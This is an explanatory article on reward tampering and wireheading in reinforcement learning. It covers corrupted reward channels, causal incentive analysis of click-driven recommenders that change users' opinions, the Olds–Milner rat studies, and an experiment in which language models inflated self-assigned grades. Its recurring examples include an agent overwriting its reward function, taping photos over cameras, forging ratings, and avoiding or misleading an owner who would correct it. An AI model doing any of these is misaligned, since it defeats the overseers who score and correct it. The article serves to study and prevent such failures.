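# Why reinforcement learning agents may manipulate their rewards, observations and overseers

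## Reward, observations and where they come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical score, its reward. The agent tries different actions and, over many rounds, comes to favour those that raise the score. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) divide the designer's job into building an agent that is good at getting reward and building something that gives reward for the right things.

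The system that produces an agent's reward is part of the world. It is usually a computer program that receives data from sensors and that people adjust. If the agent's actions can affect this system, changing it may raise the reward more than doing the task would. Researchers call such changes reward tampering.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, in which time runs in steps. At step t, the world is in a state Sₜ and the agent picks an action Aₜ. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the positions of the dirt and the furniture. For an agent acting in the wider world, Everitt and colleagues suggest,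 it could be the state of the entire universe as physics describes it. Each state also comes with a reward, Rₜ.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. In this model, the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ], over an episode of m steps.

Everitt and colleagues work with a toy example that makes this concrete. An agent walks around a small grid containing rocks and diamonds, and pushes one of them by walking into it from the next square. Part of the grid is a goal area, and the reward at each step is

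Rₜ = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

In an episode of ten states, an agent that gets one diamond into the goal area by the fourth state and leaves it there collects 1 in each of the seven states from the fourth to the tenth, for a total of 7. If it takes until the eighth state, it gets 3. If it pushes in a rock along with the diamond, the two cancel and it gets nothing. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected total. A shortcut that delivers the diamond by the second state half the time, and loses it for good the other half, has an expected total of ½ × 9 = 4.5, so the slower route that reliably earns 7 is better. Because the agent maximises a sum over the whole episode, it will also accept several steps of no reward now if the higher reward per step later makes the total larger. A detour to alter the source of the reward could increase the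 total in this way.

So far the agent has seen the whole grid, but most real agents see much less. A partially observed Markov decision process models agents that can't see the state directly and receive only an observation of it, Oₜ, such as a camera image or a GPS reading. A single observation may leave out something important, like a diamond that was in view two steps ago, so a good policy depends on the whole history of observations and actions. Agents often compress that history into a belief state, such as a probability for each possible state of the world.

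The same limit applies to whatever computes the reward. A program with a camera can count only the diamonds in a picture of the goal area, not those in the area itself.

### Intended, implemented and observed reward

In the textbook model, the reward is given and is correct by definition. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption, so they need three terms. The intended reward is the number the designers would have given if they had seen the true state of the task. The implemented reward function is the program, learned model or person with a button that turns information about the world into a number. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent.

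Suppose the program that scores the grid counts shiny rocks as diamonds. With one shiny rock in the goal area, the intended reward is −1 and the observed reward is +1. An agent that maximises observed reward will look for shiny rocks.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes the gap between intended and observed reward with a corruption function, C. In each state s, C takes the intended reward, called the "true reward" in the paper, and returns the observed reward. Where the reward channel works properly, the two are equal. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, C returns 1, the maximum, whatever the true reward is.

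However clever an agent is, it cannot notice and correct the error from the observed reward alone. Take any world whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, together with its corruption function. In a second world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function undoes that flip before doing whatever it did in the first world. The agent receives exactly the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, but whatever earns a high true reward in one earns a low true reward in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if any corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case shortfall from the best achievable true reward is at least half that of the worst policy. If the robot suspects the reward it gets in the shower, it has equally good grounds for suspecting the reward it gets for baking cakes. To do better, it needs more information, such as a set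 of states in which the designers have made sure that the reward is right (the lab where they built it, for example).

### Along the reward process

The reward process is the whole chain that produces observed reward. In a cleaning robot, for example, a camera might photograph the room and a program turn the photograph into a score, which the robot receives. Nobody can write down a formula for "clean", so the program is a model that learned from the owner's ratings of rooms, and the owner occasionally adds more ratings.

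A capable robot could interfere with this chain in several places. The reward function is a file on a computer, and anything with write access to the file can make it return the maximum for every room, or overwrite the score after the function outputs it. In a second version of Everitt and colleagues' gridworld, the agent can change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles. The robot could also change the function's inputs. If it taped a photograph of a tidy room over the lens, the program would run as written but give a high score however messy the real room was.

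The robot might also interfere with the feedback that trains the reward function by deleting bad ratings, forging good ones, or avoiding the owner when the owner comes to correct it. The owner can also be mistaken about the room, and the robot can mislead them. In that case, every rating is genuine but based on a wrong judgment.

Write-protecting the reward function does not stop an agent from tampering with the camera, and securing both does not stop it from manipulating the owner. Designers can try to isolate or encrypt the entire process, but Everitt and colleagues (2021) do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable.

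### Gaming and tampering

Reward tampering occurs when an agent inappropriately influences its own reward process. In reward gaming, as in the shiny rocks example, the agent leaves that process unchanged but gets unintended reward because the reward function is badly specified.

In 2016, Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. It found that it could score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The scoring worked as programmed and the agent did not interfere with it, but points were a poor proxy for winning. At the other extreme, an agent that breaks into its reward channel and sends itself the maximum reward is plainly tampering.

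The robot in the shower is harder to classify because it affects its sensor only by where it stands. In the 2017 formalism, the shower and the lagoon look alike, since each is a state where the observed reward is too high. But the water changes how the sensor works, whereas the lagoon does nothing to the scoreboard. Under the test in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper, an agent tampers with the inputs of a reward function if it changes the relationship between the task and what the reward function receives, beyond the range of variation that the designers meant to allow. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this is within the range. A short circuit is outside it, so the shower counts as tampering, whether or not the robot intended anything. If the sensor had left the factory with a fault that made it read "clean" in every bathroom, a robot that loitered in the bathroom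 would only be gaming.

The line between gaming and tampering is not perfectly sharp. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a kind of gaming, because it gives the reward function misleading inputs but leaves its code intact. It still counts as tampering because the sensors belong to the reward process. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process are not enough to identify tampering with the reward function. Someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the designers assumed the agent would leave alone. Which influence counts as "inappropriate" in the definition depends on those assumptions. For example, a robot that cleans well influences its owner's ratings, but this is the influence the designers intended.

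The distinction is useful despite the hard cases, because the two problems need different remedies. A better reward function would have fixed the boat's behavior, but no reward function, however good, would stop an agent that can overwrite it.

Researchers use "reward hacking" and "wireheading" in different senses. "Reward hacking" now commonly means getting unintended reward of any kind, whether by gaming or by tampering, and Amodei and colleagues used it that way in 2016. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues listed it as one of several existing names for the narrower case of an agent hijacking its reward channel, and traced that use to a 2005 book by Hutter. "Wireheading" strictly means setting the reward function or the reward signal directly, but some authors apply it to all reward tampering. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, used it for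 agents that falsify their own observations with a hypothetical device called the delusion box.

### The rats behind "wireheading"

The term "wireheading" comes from a 1969 science fiction novella by Larry Niven about people who run an electric current into the pleasure centres of their brains. Niven had real experiments to draw on.

In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University in Montreal put electrodes into rats' brains to study a region that controls sleep. One electrode missed its target, and Olds described what happened with that rat in a 1956 *Scientific American* passage reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. Whenever the rat walked into corner A of its box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back there. Soon the experimenters could steer it almost anywhere by giving it a small shock for each step. They then withheld food for 24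 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze, with mash at the end of both arms and the shock available halfway down the right one. The rat stopped where it got the shock and never reached the food.

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported an experiment in which rats could press a lever to send electric current into their own brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours each press delivered current, and for the next thirty minutes presses did nothing. Olds and Milner called the reward's control over the animal's behaviour "extreme" when the electrode was in the septal area, a region just above the hypothalamus. At some other sites the animals did all they could to avoid the current, and at many it made no difference. The first rat in the lever box pressed about once every five seconds. When the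 experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

Retellings tend to describe the rats as more desperate than that. Everitt and colleagues describe them as "even forgetting to eat and sleep". *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews later measurements that support this description for only some electrode sites. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had one hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had the full 24, apparently because it was sated.

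Hibbard compares the rat's lever, which raised its reward, to the delusion box, which raises a software agent's observed reward. One difference is that the experimenters had installed the lever, so the rat only had to find it, which took no insight. Olds notes that even with no current, rats in his apparatus stepped on the lever about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay where they would press it when they looked out of the only opening.

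### Planning for reward and being shaped by it

An agent can end up at the lever in two ways, one of which is by planning. A planning agent predicts what each course of action would lead to, adds up the reward it expects, and picks the course with the highest total. It could go straight to a lever it had never touched if its model of the world predicted a large reward there.

Or reward may have shaped the agent's policy in training. The training algorithm made actions that came before reward more likely, and the result is a mapping from observations to actions. This policy need not contain any prediction of reward or preference for it. The agent will press the lever if doing so led to reward during training, or if the lever resembles something that led to reward.

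Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether an animal is seeking a reward or repeating what earlier rewards reinforced. Olds worried that his rats might press the pedal out of a compulsion caused by the small box, so he had rats run a maze to reach it. Their first run of the day, before they had felt any current that day, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. This counts against a compulsion caused by the box, but it fits about equally well with rats expecting the current at the end of the maze and with earlier rewards having reinforced the route.

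Everitt and colleagues use "reinforcement learning agent" for any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal, however it does so. They set aside the case, which Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019, of a trained model that is itself an optimiser and may have a different objective from the one it was trained on. Whether trained policies come to pursue reward is a separate question from how an agent that pursues reward would behave.

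## What it means to have an incentive to control a variable

A cleaning robot that maximises observed reward could scratch the floor behind the sofa, where its camera can't see, or tape a photograph of a tidy room over the lens, but only the photograph would increase its reward. A causal influence diagram shows what an agent's actions affect and what affects its reward, and we need to know both to predict which parts of the world the agent will try to change.

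### Nodes and arrows

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems. Its running example is an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user and gets its reward from clicks. The diagram for this example has five nodes, one for each variable.

"Posts to show" is the decision node, usually drawn as a rectangle, and the agent chooses its value. "Clicks" is the utility node, usually drawn as a diamond. The agent chooses its policy to maximize the expected value of this node, or the expected sum if there are several utility nodes. For a reinforcement learning agent, utility is observed reward. The other three nodes are ordinary variables: the user's original opinions, the algorithm's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing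 the posts.

An arrow means that one variable directly influences another. The user's original opinions influence both the algorithm's model and the user's later opinions. The posts also influence the later opinions, and clicks depend on both the posts and the later opinions. Arrows into a decision node, called information links and often drawn as dotted lines, show what the agent knows when it chooses. Here the only information link runs from the algorithm's model to the posts, because the algorithm can't see the user's opinions directly. Arrows can't form a loop, so an agent can't observe the results of a decision before making it.

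The diagram shows which variables can depend on which others, but not how strongly or whether the effect is positive or negative. Calculating anything requires a rule for each variable that gives its value as a function of the variables with arrows into it and some random factor. The decision has no such rule until the agent adopts a policy. The definitions of incentives below apply to a diagram with its rules filled in, whereas the theorems concern what is possible given the diagram alone.

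### Value of control

A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could get more utility by setting X itself. More exactly, let the agent choose its policy π as usual, and then let it also choose the rule g that determines X. The value of control is positive if

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U, when X follows g].

The new rule can use only the variables that already had arrows into X, so the agent can't make X depend on information that those variables don't contain.

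Value of control measures how useful it would be for an agent to control a variable, regardless of whether it can. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used this as its definition of an incentive to influence a variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objected that the definition includes things an agent can't bring about. Under it, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if none of its moves could cause that.

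When there is a single decision node, the diagram alone shows whether X can have positive value of control, meaning that X has it under at least one way of filling in the rules. The test uses the reduced graph, which is the diagram without the information links that an optimal agent can ignore. An agent can ignore an observation if, given its decision and everything else it observes, the observation adds no information about any utility the decision can affect. X can have positive value of control if and only if a chain of arrows leads from X to a utility node in the reduced graph.

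A fitness example from the 2019 paper shows why one has to remove these links. Suppose a system recommends how many calories a user should eat. It can't measure the user's physical activity, but it receives a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone. In the full diagram, arrows lead from the estimate to the recommendation and on to the user's fitness. But the estimate adds no information to the step count, so the system can ignore it, and calculating it differently from the step count wouldn't help. Removing the estimate's information link leaves no path from the estimate to fitness. The step count keeps its link because a more accurate pedometer could improve the recommendation.

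If the reduced graph has no path from X to utility, control of X is worthless. This is because, whatever rule X follows, some optimal policy ignores the unnecessary observations, and under that policy X can affect utility only along arrows in the reduced graph. Conversely, if there is a path, one can always choose rules under which control of X either raises utility directly or gives the agent better information.

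In the click diagram, all four variables other than the decision pass this test, even the user's original opinions, which the user formed before the algorithm showed anything.

### Control through the decision

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X when its utility would be different if its decision had affected X differently and everything else had stayed the same. It therefore has no such incentive on variables its decision can't affect.

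To define it, take an optimal agent and let it make its usual decision. Then give X the value it would have had if the decision had been d instead, and write this value as X(d). The decision's other effects stay as they were. U(X(d)) is the utility that results. This is a nested counterfactual: one first works out what X would have been under a different decision, and then what utility would have been with that value of X. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

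E[U(X(d)) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes].

Carey and colleagues state that one alternative decision d for which the two sides differ is enough for the incentive to exist. The incentive is called "instrumental" because controlling X is a means of getting utility.

A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to a utility node. If no chain leads from the decision to X, then X(d) equals X for every d. If no chain leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not change utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive.

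Everitt and colleagues show that a path is enough to make the incentive possible by constructing an example. The decision can be 0 or 1, every variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The agent's best choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X is then set to the value it would have had under a choice of 0, everything after X on the path copies that 0, and utility drops to 0.

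This criterion doesn't need the reduced graph. X comes after the decision and arrows can't form a loop, so a path from X to utility can't pass back through the decision.

| Variable in the click diagram | Can have positive value of control | Can have an instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | No |
| Model of original opinions | Yes, through the choice of posts | No |
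| Influenced opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Yes | Yes |

The designers wanted the algorithm to have an incentive to control clicks. Its incentive to control the user's opinions is a problem, because it may get more clicks by changing what the user thinks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that it might show posts that provoke strong emotions, since an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. An implemented reward function that the agent can alter similarly lies between the agent's actions and its observed reward.

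### How much of the gain runs through opinion

Suppose the algorithm fills a user's feed for a month with either political or apolitical posts. The first few political posts change the user's opinion, but apolitical posts don't. The algorithm's utility is the probability that the user clicks on a post shown after the first few.

| | Opinion unchanged | Opinion changed |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 0.3 | 0.3 |
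| Political posts | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The algorithm can get a click probability of 0.3 with apolitical posts or 0.6 with political ones, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. To test for an instrumental control incentive, we keep the political posts but give the user the opinion they would have had after a month of apolitical ones. The opinion is then unchanged, and the click probability is 0.4. Because this differs from 0.6, the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

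Switching from apolitical to political posts raises the probability by 0.3 in total. Of this, 0.1 comes from the posts themselves (0.4 − 0.3) and 0.2 comes through the changed opinion (0.6 − 0.4). Statisticians call an effect that runs through an intermediate variable an indirect effect. Its size here depends on which posts the user sees. If the user sees only apolitical posts, changing the opinion would add nothing, because the probability is 0.3 either way. The definition of the incentive uses the optimal policy, under which the indirect effect is 0.2.

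In this example, the user's later opinion has an instrumental control incentive but no positive value of control. The political posts already change it every time, so an algorithm that could set the opinion directly would still get at most 0.6. If political posts changed only half of the users' opinions, the algorithm would get 0.5 on average by showing them, and setting opinions directly would add 0.1. Any diagram that allows an instrumental control incentive on X also allows positive value of control, but a particular case can have the incentive without the positive value.

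The incentive also makes no difference to the decision here, because the agent would choose political posts even if they didn't change the user's opinion (0.4 against 0.3). If the 0.4 were 0.25, the agent would choose them only because they change the opinion.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

On the path through opinion, posts influence the user's opinion, which then influences the clicks that the algorithm is rewarded for. As Carey and colleagues note, designers can do little about how posts influence opinions, but they can change the reward. They could train a separate model to predict how the original user would respond to each post, and reward the algorithm for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The posts would still influence the user's opinion, but no arrow would lead from the changed opinion to utility. The algorithm would still have an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and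 so to choose posts that the original user would like.

With the numbers in the table, an accurate model of the original user predicts a click probability of 0.3 for apolitical posts and 0.4 for political ones. The algorithm therefore still shows political posts and the user's opinion still changes, but the change no longer increases the reward. In the version where an unchanged user clicks on political posts with probability 0.25, the new reward makes the algorithm switch to apolitical posts, because 0.3 is higher than 0.25. Under the old reward, it would have shown political posts and received a reward of 0.6.

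This works only if the model's predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user. Suppose half of the users in its training data had already changed their opinions. In the 0.25 version, the model would then predict (0.25 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.425 for political posts, and the algorithm would go back to showing them. It would be choosing posts that change opinions even though the diagram has no path through opinion. Carey and colleagues warn about proxies like this, where an incentive on one variable produces the same decisions as an incentive on another. They suggest collecting the training data by showing each user only one post, or using a model that treats posts as independent of one another.

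Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, proposes instead using as the reward the number of clicks the user would have given after viewing inert content that left their preferences unchanged. Nobody can observe this number, because real users respond with the opinions they actually have. Carey cites Carroll et al. (2022), who give assumptions under which one can infer it from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour.

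Both proposals are path-specific objectives, a term that Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2022. The agent maximises its utility as if it could not influence some delicate variable, such as the user's opinion, but it has no reason to protect that variable. As Carey notes, the method is safe only if the variable can withstand influence that the agent has no incentive to exert, and it is an open question when it can. In the 0.4 version above, the opinion changes even though the agent has no incentive to change it.

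### Getting the arrows right

The criteria are most useful for ruling incentives out. If no path runs from the decision through X to utility, there is no instrumental control incentive on X, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If there is such a path, an incentive is possible but not guaranteed. For example, the diagram might have an arrow from posts to opinion even though none of the posts available to the algorithm could change anyone's opinion, in which case the algorithm would have no incentive to control opinion.

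The criteria also don't measure how strong an incentive is. If a user whose opinion had not changed clicked on political posts with probability 0.59 instead of 0.4, the part of the gain that comes from changing the user's opinion would be 0.01 instead of 0.2, but the diagram would look the same. A designer choosing between two systems with the same diagram has to find these numbers another way.

Identifying an incentive also requires knowing the causal structure, which ordinary data may not reveal. Suppose the company keeps only the click rates from the end of the month, which are 0.3 for apolitical feeds and 0.6 for political ones. These rates fit the table, but they would fit equally well if opinions had no effect on clicks and people simply found political posts more interesting. Data on how users respond to their first political post could help distinguish the two explanations. *Agent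 Incentives* includes a pair of diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy, although only one has an arrow from X to utility and so allows an instrumental control incentive on X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues likewise report in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model.

This is less of a problem for the parts of the diagram that the designers built. They know what the reward program receives as input because they wrote the program, but they are much less likely to know how a month of political posts affects a reader. Influences that come and go over time are also hard to represent in a causal diagram.

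Finally, the theorems cover only diagrams with one decision node. Such diagrams can represent supervised learning, where a system predicts labels for examples, and also reinforcement learning if one treats the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. One can sometimes reduce a diagram with several decisions to one decision by fixing the policy for the later ones in advance. A general theory is harder, and even for the simpler question of which observations an optimal agent needs, Carey's 2024 thesis offers only a step toward a complete criterion for the harder diagrams with several decisions.

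### Side effects and intentions

An agent can have a large effect on something without any incentive to control it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob's decision affects the car, but the car has no effect on his utility, so he has no instrumental control incentive on it. Carey defines impact incentives to cover such cases. They include an agent's influence on a variable even when that influence is only a side effect.

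An instrumental control incentive also doesn't show which direction of change in a variable would benefit the agent. Suppose political posts tire users, and this tiredness lowers the click probability from 0.7 to 0.6, but showing the posts is still optimal. Because the posts' effect on tiredness changes the click probability, the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on tiredness, even though it would get more clicks if users weren't tired.

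An agent intends an effect if the effect is part of why it acted. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob starts a fire that gets him insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. The full definition also allows several outcomes to form the reason for an action together, and excludes any outcome that isn't a necessary part of that reason.

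Intention requires the same path through a diagram as an instrumental control incentive, but the two can differ once the diagram is given numbers. In the click example, even if the user's opinion were guaranteed to change, showing apolitical posts would still earn only 0.3, well short of 0.6. By this definition, the algorithm didn't intend to change the user's opinion, although it had an instrumental control incentive on it.

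Suppose the algorithm can also show political posts too bland to change anyone's opinion. Users click on these posts with probability 0.4 if their opinion is unchanged and 0.6 if it has changed. If the opinion were guaranteed to change anyway, the bland posts would be as good as the persuasive ones. Changing the opinion is now the algorithm's reason for choosing the persuasive posts, so it counts as intended. Whether an agent intended an effect can therefore depend on what other options it had.

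Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle in that way.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

These incentives all describe agents with optimal policies. A trained system's policy may not be optimal, or several policies may be equally good. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that knows a user's taste and can get the user to watch either by matching that taste or by showing addictive content. Both policies are optimal, so the objective alone doesn't determine which one training will produce.

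A policy can also be optimal throughout training and still not pursue what earned the reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin, which is normally at the right end. Its moves affect whether it gets the coin, which affects its reward, so a diagram of the training task has a path from its moves to its reward through the coin. But when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and kept running to the right.

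Ward and colleagues use this result to show how one might infer intention from behaviour. The test is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

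The same test gave mixed results with the language model GPT-4. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had intended the user to get an ambulance. But in another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but it more likely refused because the added sentence drew attention to what the text was for. The test requires the experimenter to guarantee one outcome and leave everything else unchanged, which is hard to do by adding a sentence to a prompt.

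## Rewriting the reward function or the reward signal

An agent may be able to change its reward function, or the number that function returns, without any obvious access to the program. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent that could only make game moves might use the bug to give itself the maximum score.

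### Choosing what counts as the reward function

Everitt and colleagues define an agent as tampering with its reward function if it influences the function by violating a condition that the designers assumed would hold. The designers also assume that under these conditions the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least after some corrections. They often leave these assumptions unstated. Typically, the conditions are that the agent won't change the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the function. An agent that goes to its owner and receives a correction also influences its reward function, but this isn't tampering, because the designers expected it.

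Everitt and colleagues treat the reward function as a formula R with adjustable parameters Θ. The designers intend the setting Θ\*, and the setting at time t is Θₜ. The observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), and the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ\*). The next setting, Θₜ₊₁, can depend on the current setting, the intended setting, the state and the agent's action. This dependence covers both the user's corrections and the agent's interference. The designers' conditions are a set of permitted combinations of state and action.

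A standard Markov decision process can contain all the same events, but it doesn't distinguish tampering from other actions. If we include Θₜ in the state, reward becomes a fixed function of this larger state, and an agent that increases its reward by changing Θₜ has only moved to a state with a higher reward, as a good agent should. A puzzle game in which players flip a switch and then collect everything in sight could have exactly the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, and flipping the switch would be part of playing it well. The two cases differ only in what the designers say counts as the reward function.

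### One diamond and two rocks

The second version of Everitt and colleagues' gridworld contains one diamond, two rocks, a user, and two tiles that control the reward function:

Rₜ = Θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. The parameters start reversed, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. If the agent visits the user, they are set to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Each parameter also flips when the agent steps on its tile. The designers assume that the agent will visit the user on its way and stay off the tiles.

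| What the agent does | Θ(diamond), Θ(rock) | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and collects the diamond | +1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and collects both rocks | −1, +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, flips Θ(diamond), collects everything | +1, +1 | 3 | −1 |

The table gives the reward per step once everything is in place. An optimal agent that maximises observed reward will set both parameters to +1 and collect the diamond and the rocks. Avoiding the user and collecting rocks also counts as tampering, even though the agent never touches the parameters, because the designers were relying on the user's correction.

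Tampering takes time, so it yields more reward than honest behavior only if the episode is long enough. Suppose the honest agent has its diamond in place with 30 steps left and collects 30. If the tampering agent needs 15 more steps to get everything in place, it then collects 3 × 15 = 45, while the intended total is −15. If the honest agent finishes with only 20 steps left, it collects 20, and the tampering agent has time to collect only 3 × 5 = 15.

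In the causal influence diagram, the agent can rewrite its reward function through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. Its action changes the function's parameters, which change the reward. The designers wanted the agent to use the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ instead, and earn its reward by moving objects around.

The test for an instrumental control incentive shows how much the agent gains by changing the parameters. Here it treats the choice of policy as a single decision. It keeps the diamond and both rocks in the goal area, where the tampering agent put them, but gives the parameters the values they would have had if the agent had been honest. The observed reward falls from 3 to −1, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the parameters. The honest agent's reward is 1. Adding two rocks to the goal area lowers it by 2, to −1, and changing the parameter for rocks from −1 to +1 then raises it by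 4, to 3.

An agent would have no reason to change its reward function if that function already gave the maximum reward in every state. An agent would also gain nothing from flipping the diamond tile if it judged future states by its present reward function, which counts diamonds as −1.

### When tampering is always the better choice

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) proves that under certain conditions an optimal agent will tamper in every state. The agent's reward is between 0 and 1 and depends on its observation. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Task-focused actions change what the agent observes only by changing the state of the world, while a wireheading action, w, changes the observation directly.

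The proof has three assumptions: the agent can take w in every state, w always brings an expected reward of 1, and no task-focused action brings an expected reward of more than r, where r is less than 1.

An agent that takes w forever collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because no reward is higher than 1. If the agent takes a task-focused action first, it gets at most r for that step. After that, it gets at most γ/(1 − γ), which is the best possible total delayed by one step. Because 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), taking w first is better by at least

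[1 + γ/(1 − γ)] − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r,

which is greater than 0. This holds in every state, so an optimal agent never takes a task-focused action.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and r be 0.8. Wireheading forever is worth 10. Working for one step and then wireheading is worth at most 0.8 + 9 = 9.8, and working forever is worth at most 8.

The assumption that w is always available is strong. In the gridworld, the agent has to walk to a tile before it can change anything. If an agent with the numbers above had to take ten unrewarded steps to reach its reward channel, the trip would be worth 0.9¹⁰ × 10 ≈ 3.5. Working would be better if it reliably gave a reward of 0.8 per step, since that is worth 8. A more patient agent, with a γ of 0.99, would make the trip, since the trip is worth about 90 and working forever is worth 80. The assumption also rules out anyone noticing the tampering and switching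 the agent off, because w has to remain available and keep giving a reward of 1.

If w gave less reward than honest work, the agent would have no reason to take it. The agent could be indifferent between the two if honest work also gave a reward of 1, as it might on a task that the agent can do perfectly and the designers can score correctly.

The lemma is about optimal policies, and doesn't address whether a learning agent will find w.

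A system with access to its scoring machinery also needs the skill to use it. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that searched for new concepts and rules of thumb, and designed the winning fleets for a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. Eurisko scored its concepts from 0 to 1000 for how useful they had been, and kept the scores in the same knowledge base as its rules and control program. Lenat originally hoped that it would make useful changes to the control program, but its attempts always caused bugs.

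### Language models that set their own reward

Africa and Ting tested whether a language model would learn to wirehead during training when the wireheading action was very easy to find. In their main condition, called Selfgrade, the model answered a question and then graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and this grade became its reward. The model could get the maximum reward just by writing a grade of 1, even if its answer was nonsense. This is much simpler than what language models do when they edit their graders' code.

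In the Honest condition, the model went through the same two steps, but its reward was an external score for the answer. In the Control condition, the model gave no grade and its reward was again the external score. Selfgrade and Honest differed only in whether the grade determined the reward, so any extra inflation in Selfgrade must come from that difference.

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. The external score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary.

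With Llama on the summarisation task, reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. In Control, where the reward came from the external score, both were about 0.20, so the Selfgrade model got higher rewards for worse summaries.

Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, so more than half of the inflation occurred even when high grades earned no reward. Some of this may come from ROUGE, which can give a good summary a low score if its wording differs from the reference. The difference between the two conditions, 0.37, is a better estimate of the effect of letting the model set its own reward.

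In Selfgrade, inflation was about 0.20 on film reviews, and grades on arithmetic were also inflated. In Honest, inflation was close to zero or negative on both tasks.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was highest on summarisation because the quality of a summary is ambiguous, which makes the certain reward from a high grade more attractive early in training. But accuracy also caps inflation. A grade can't be higher than 1, so a model that gets 80% of its answers right can't have an inflation of more than 0.2. Lower inflation on the easier tasks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models had a weaker tendency to raise their grades.

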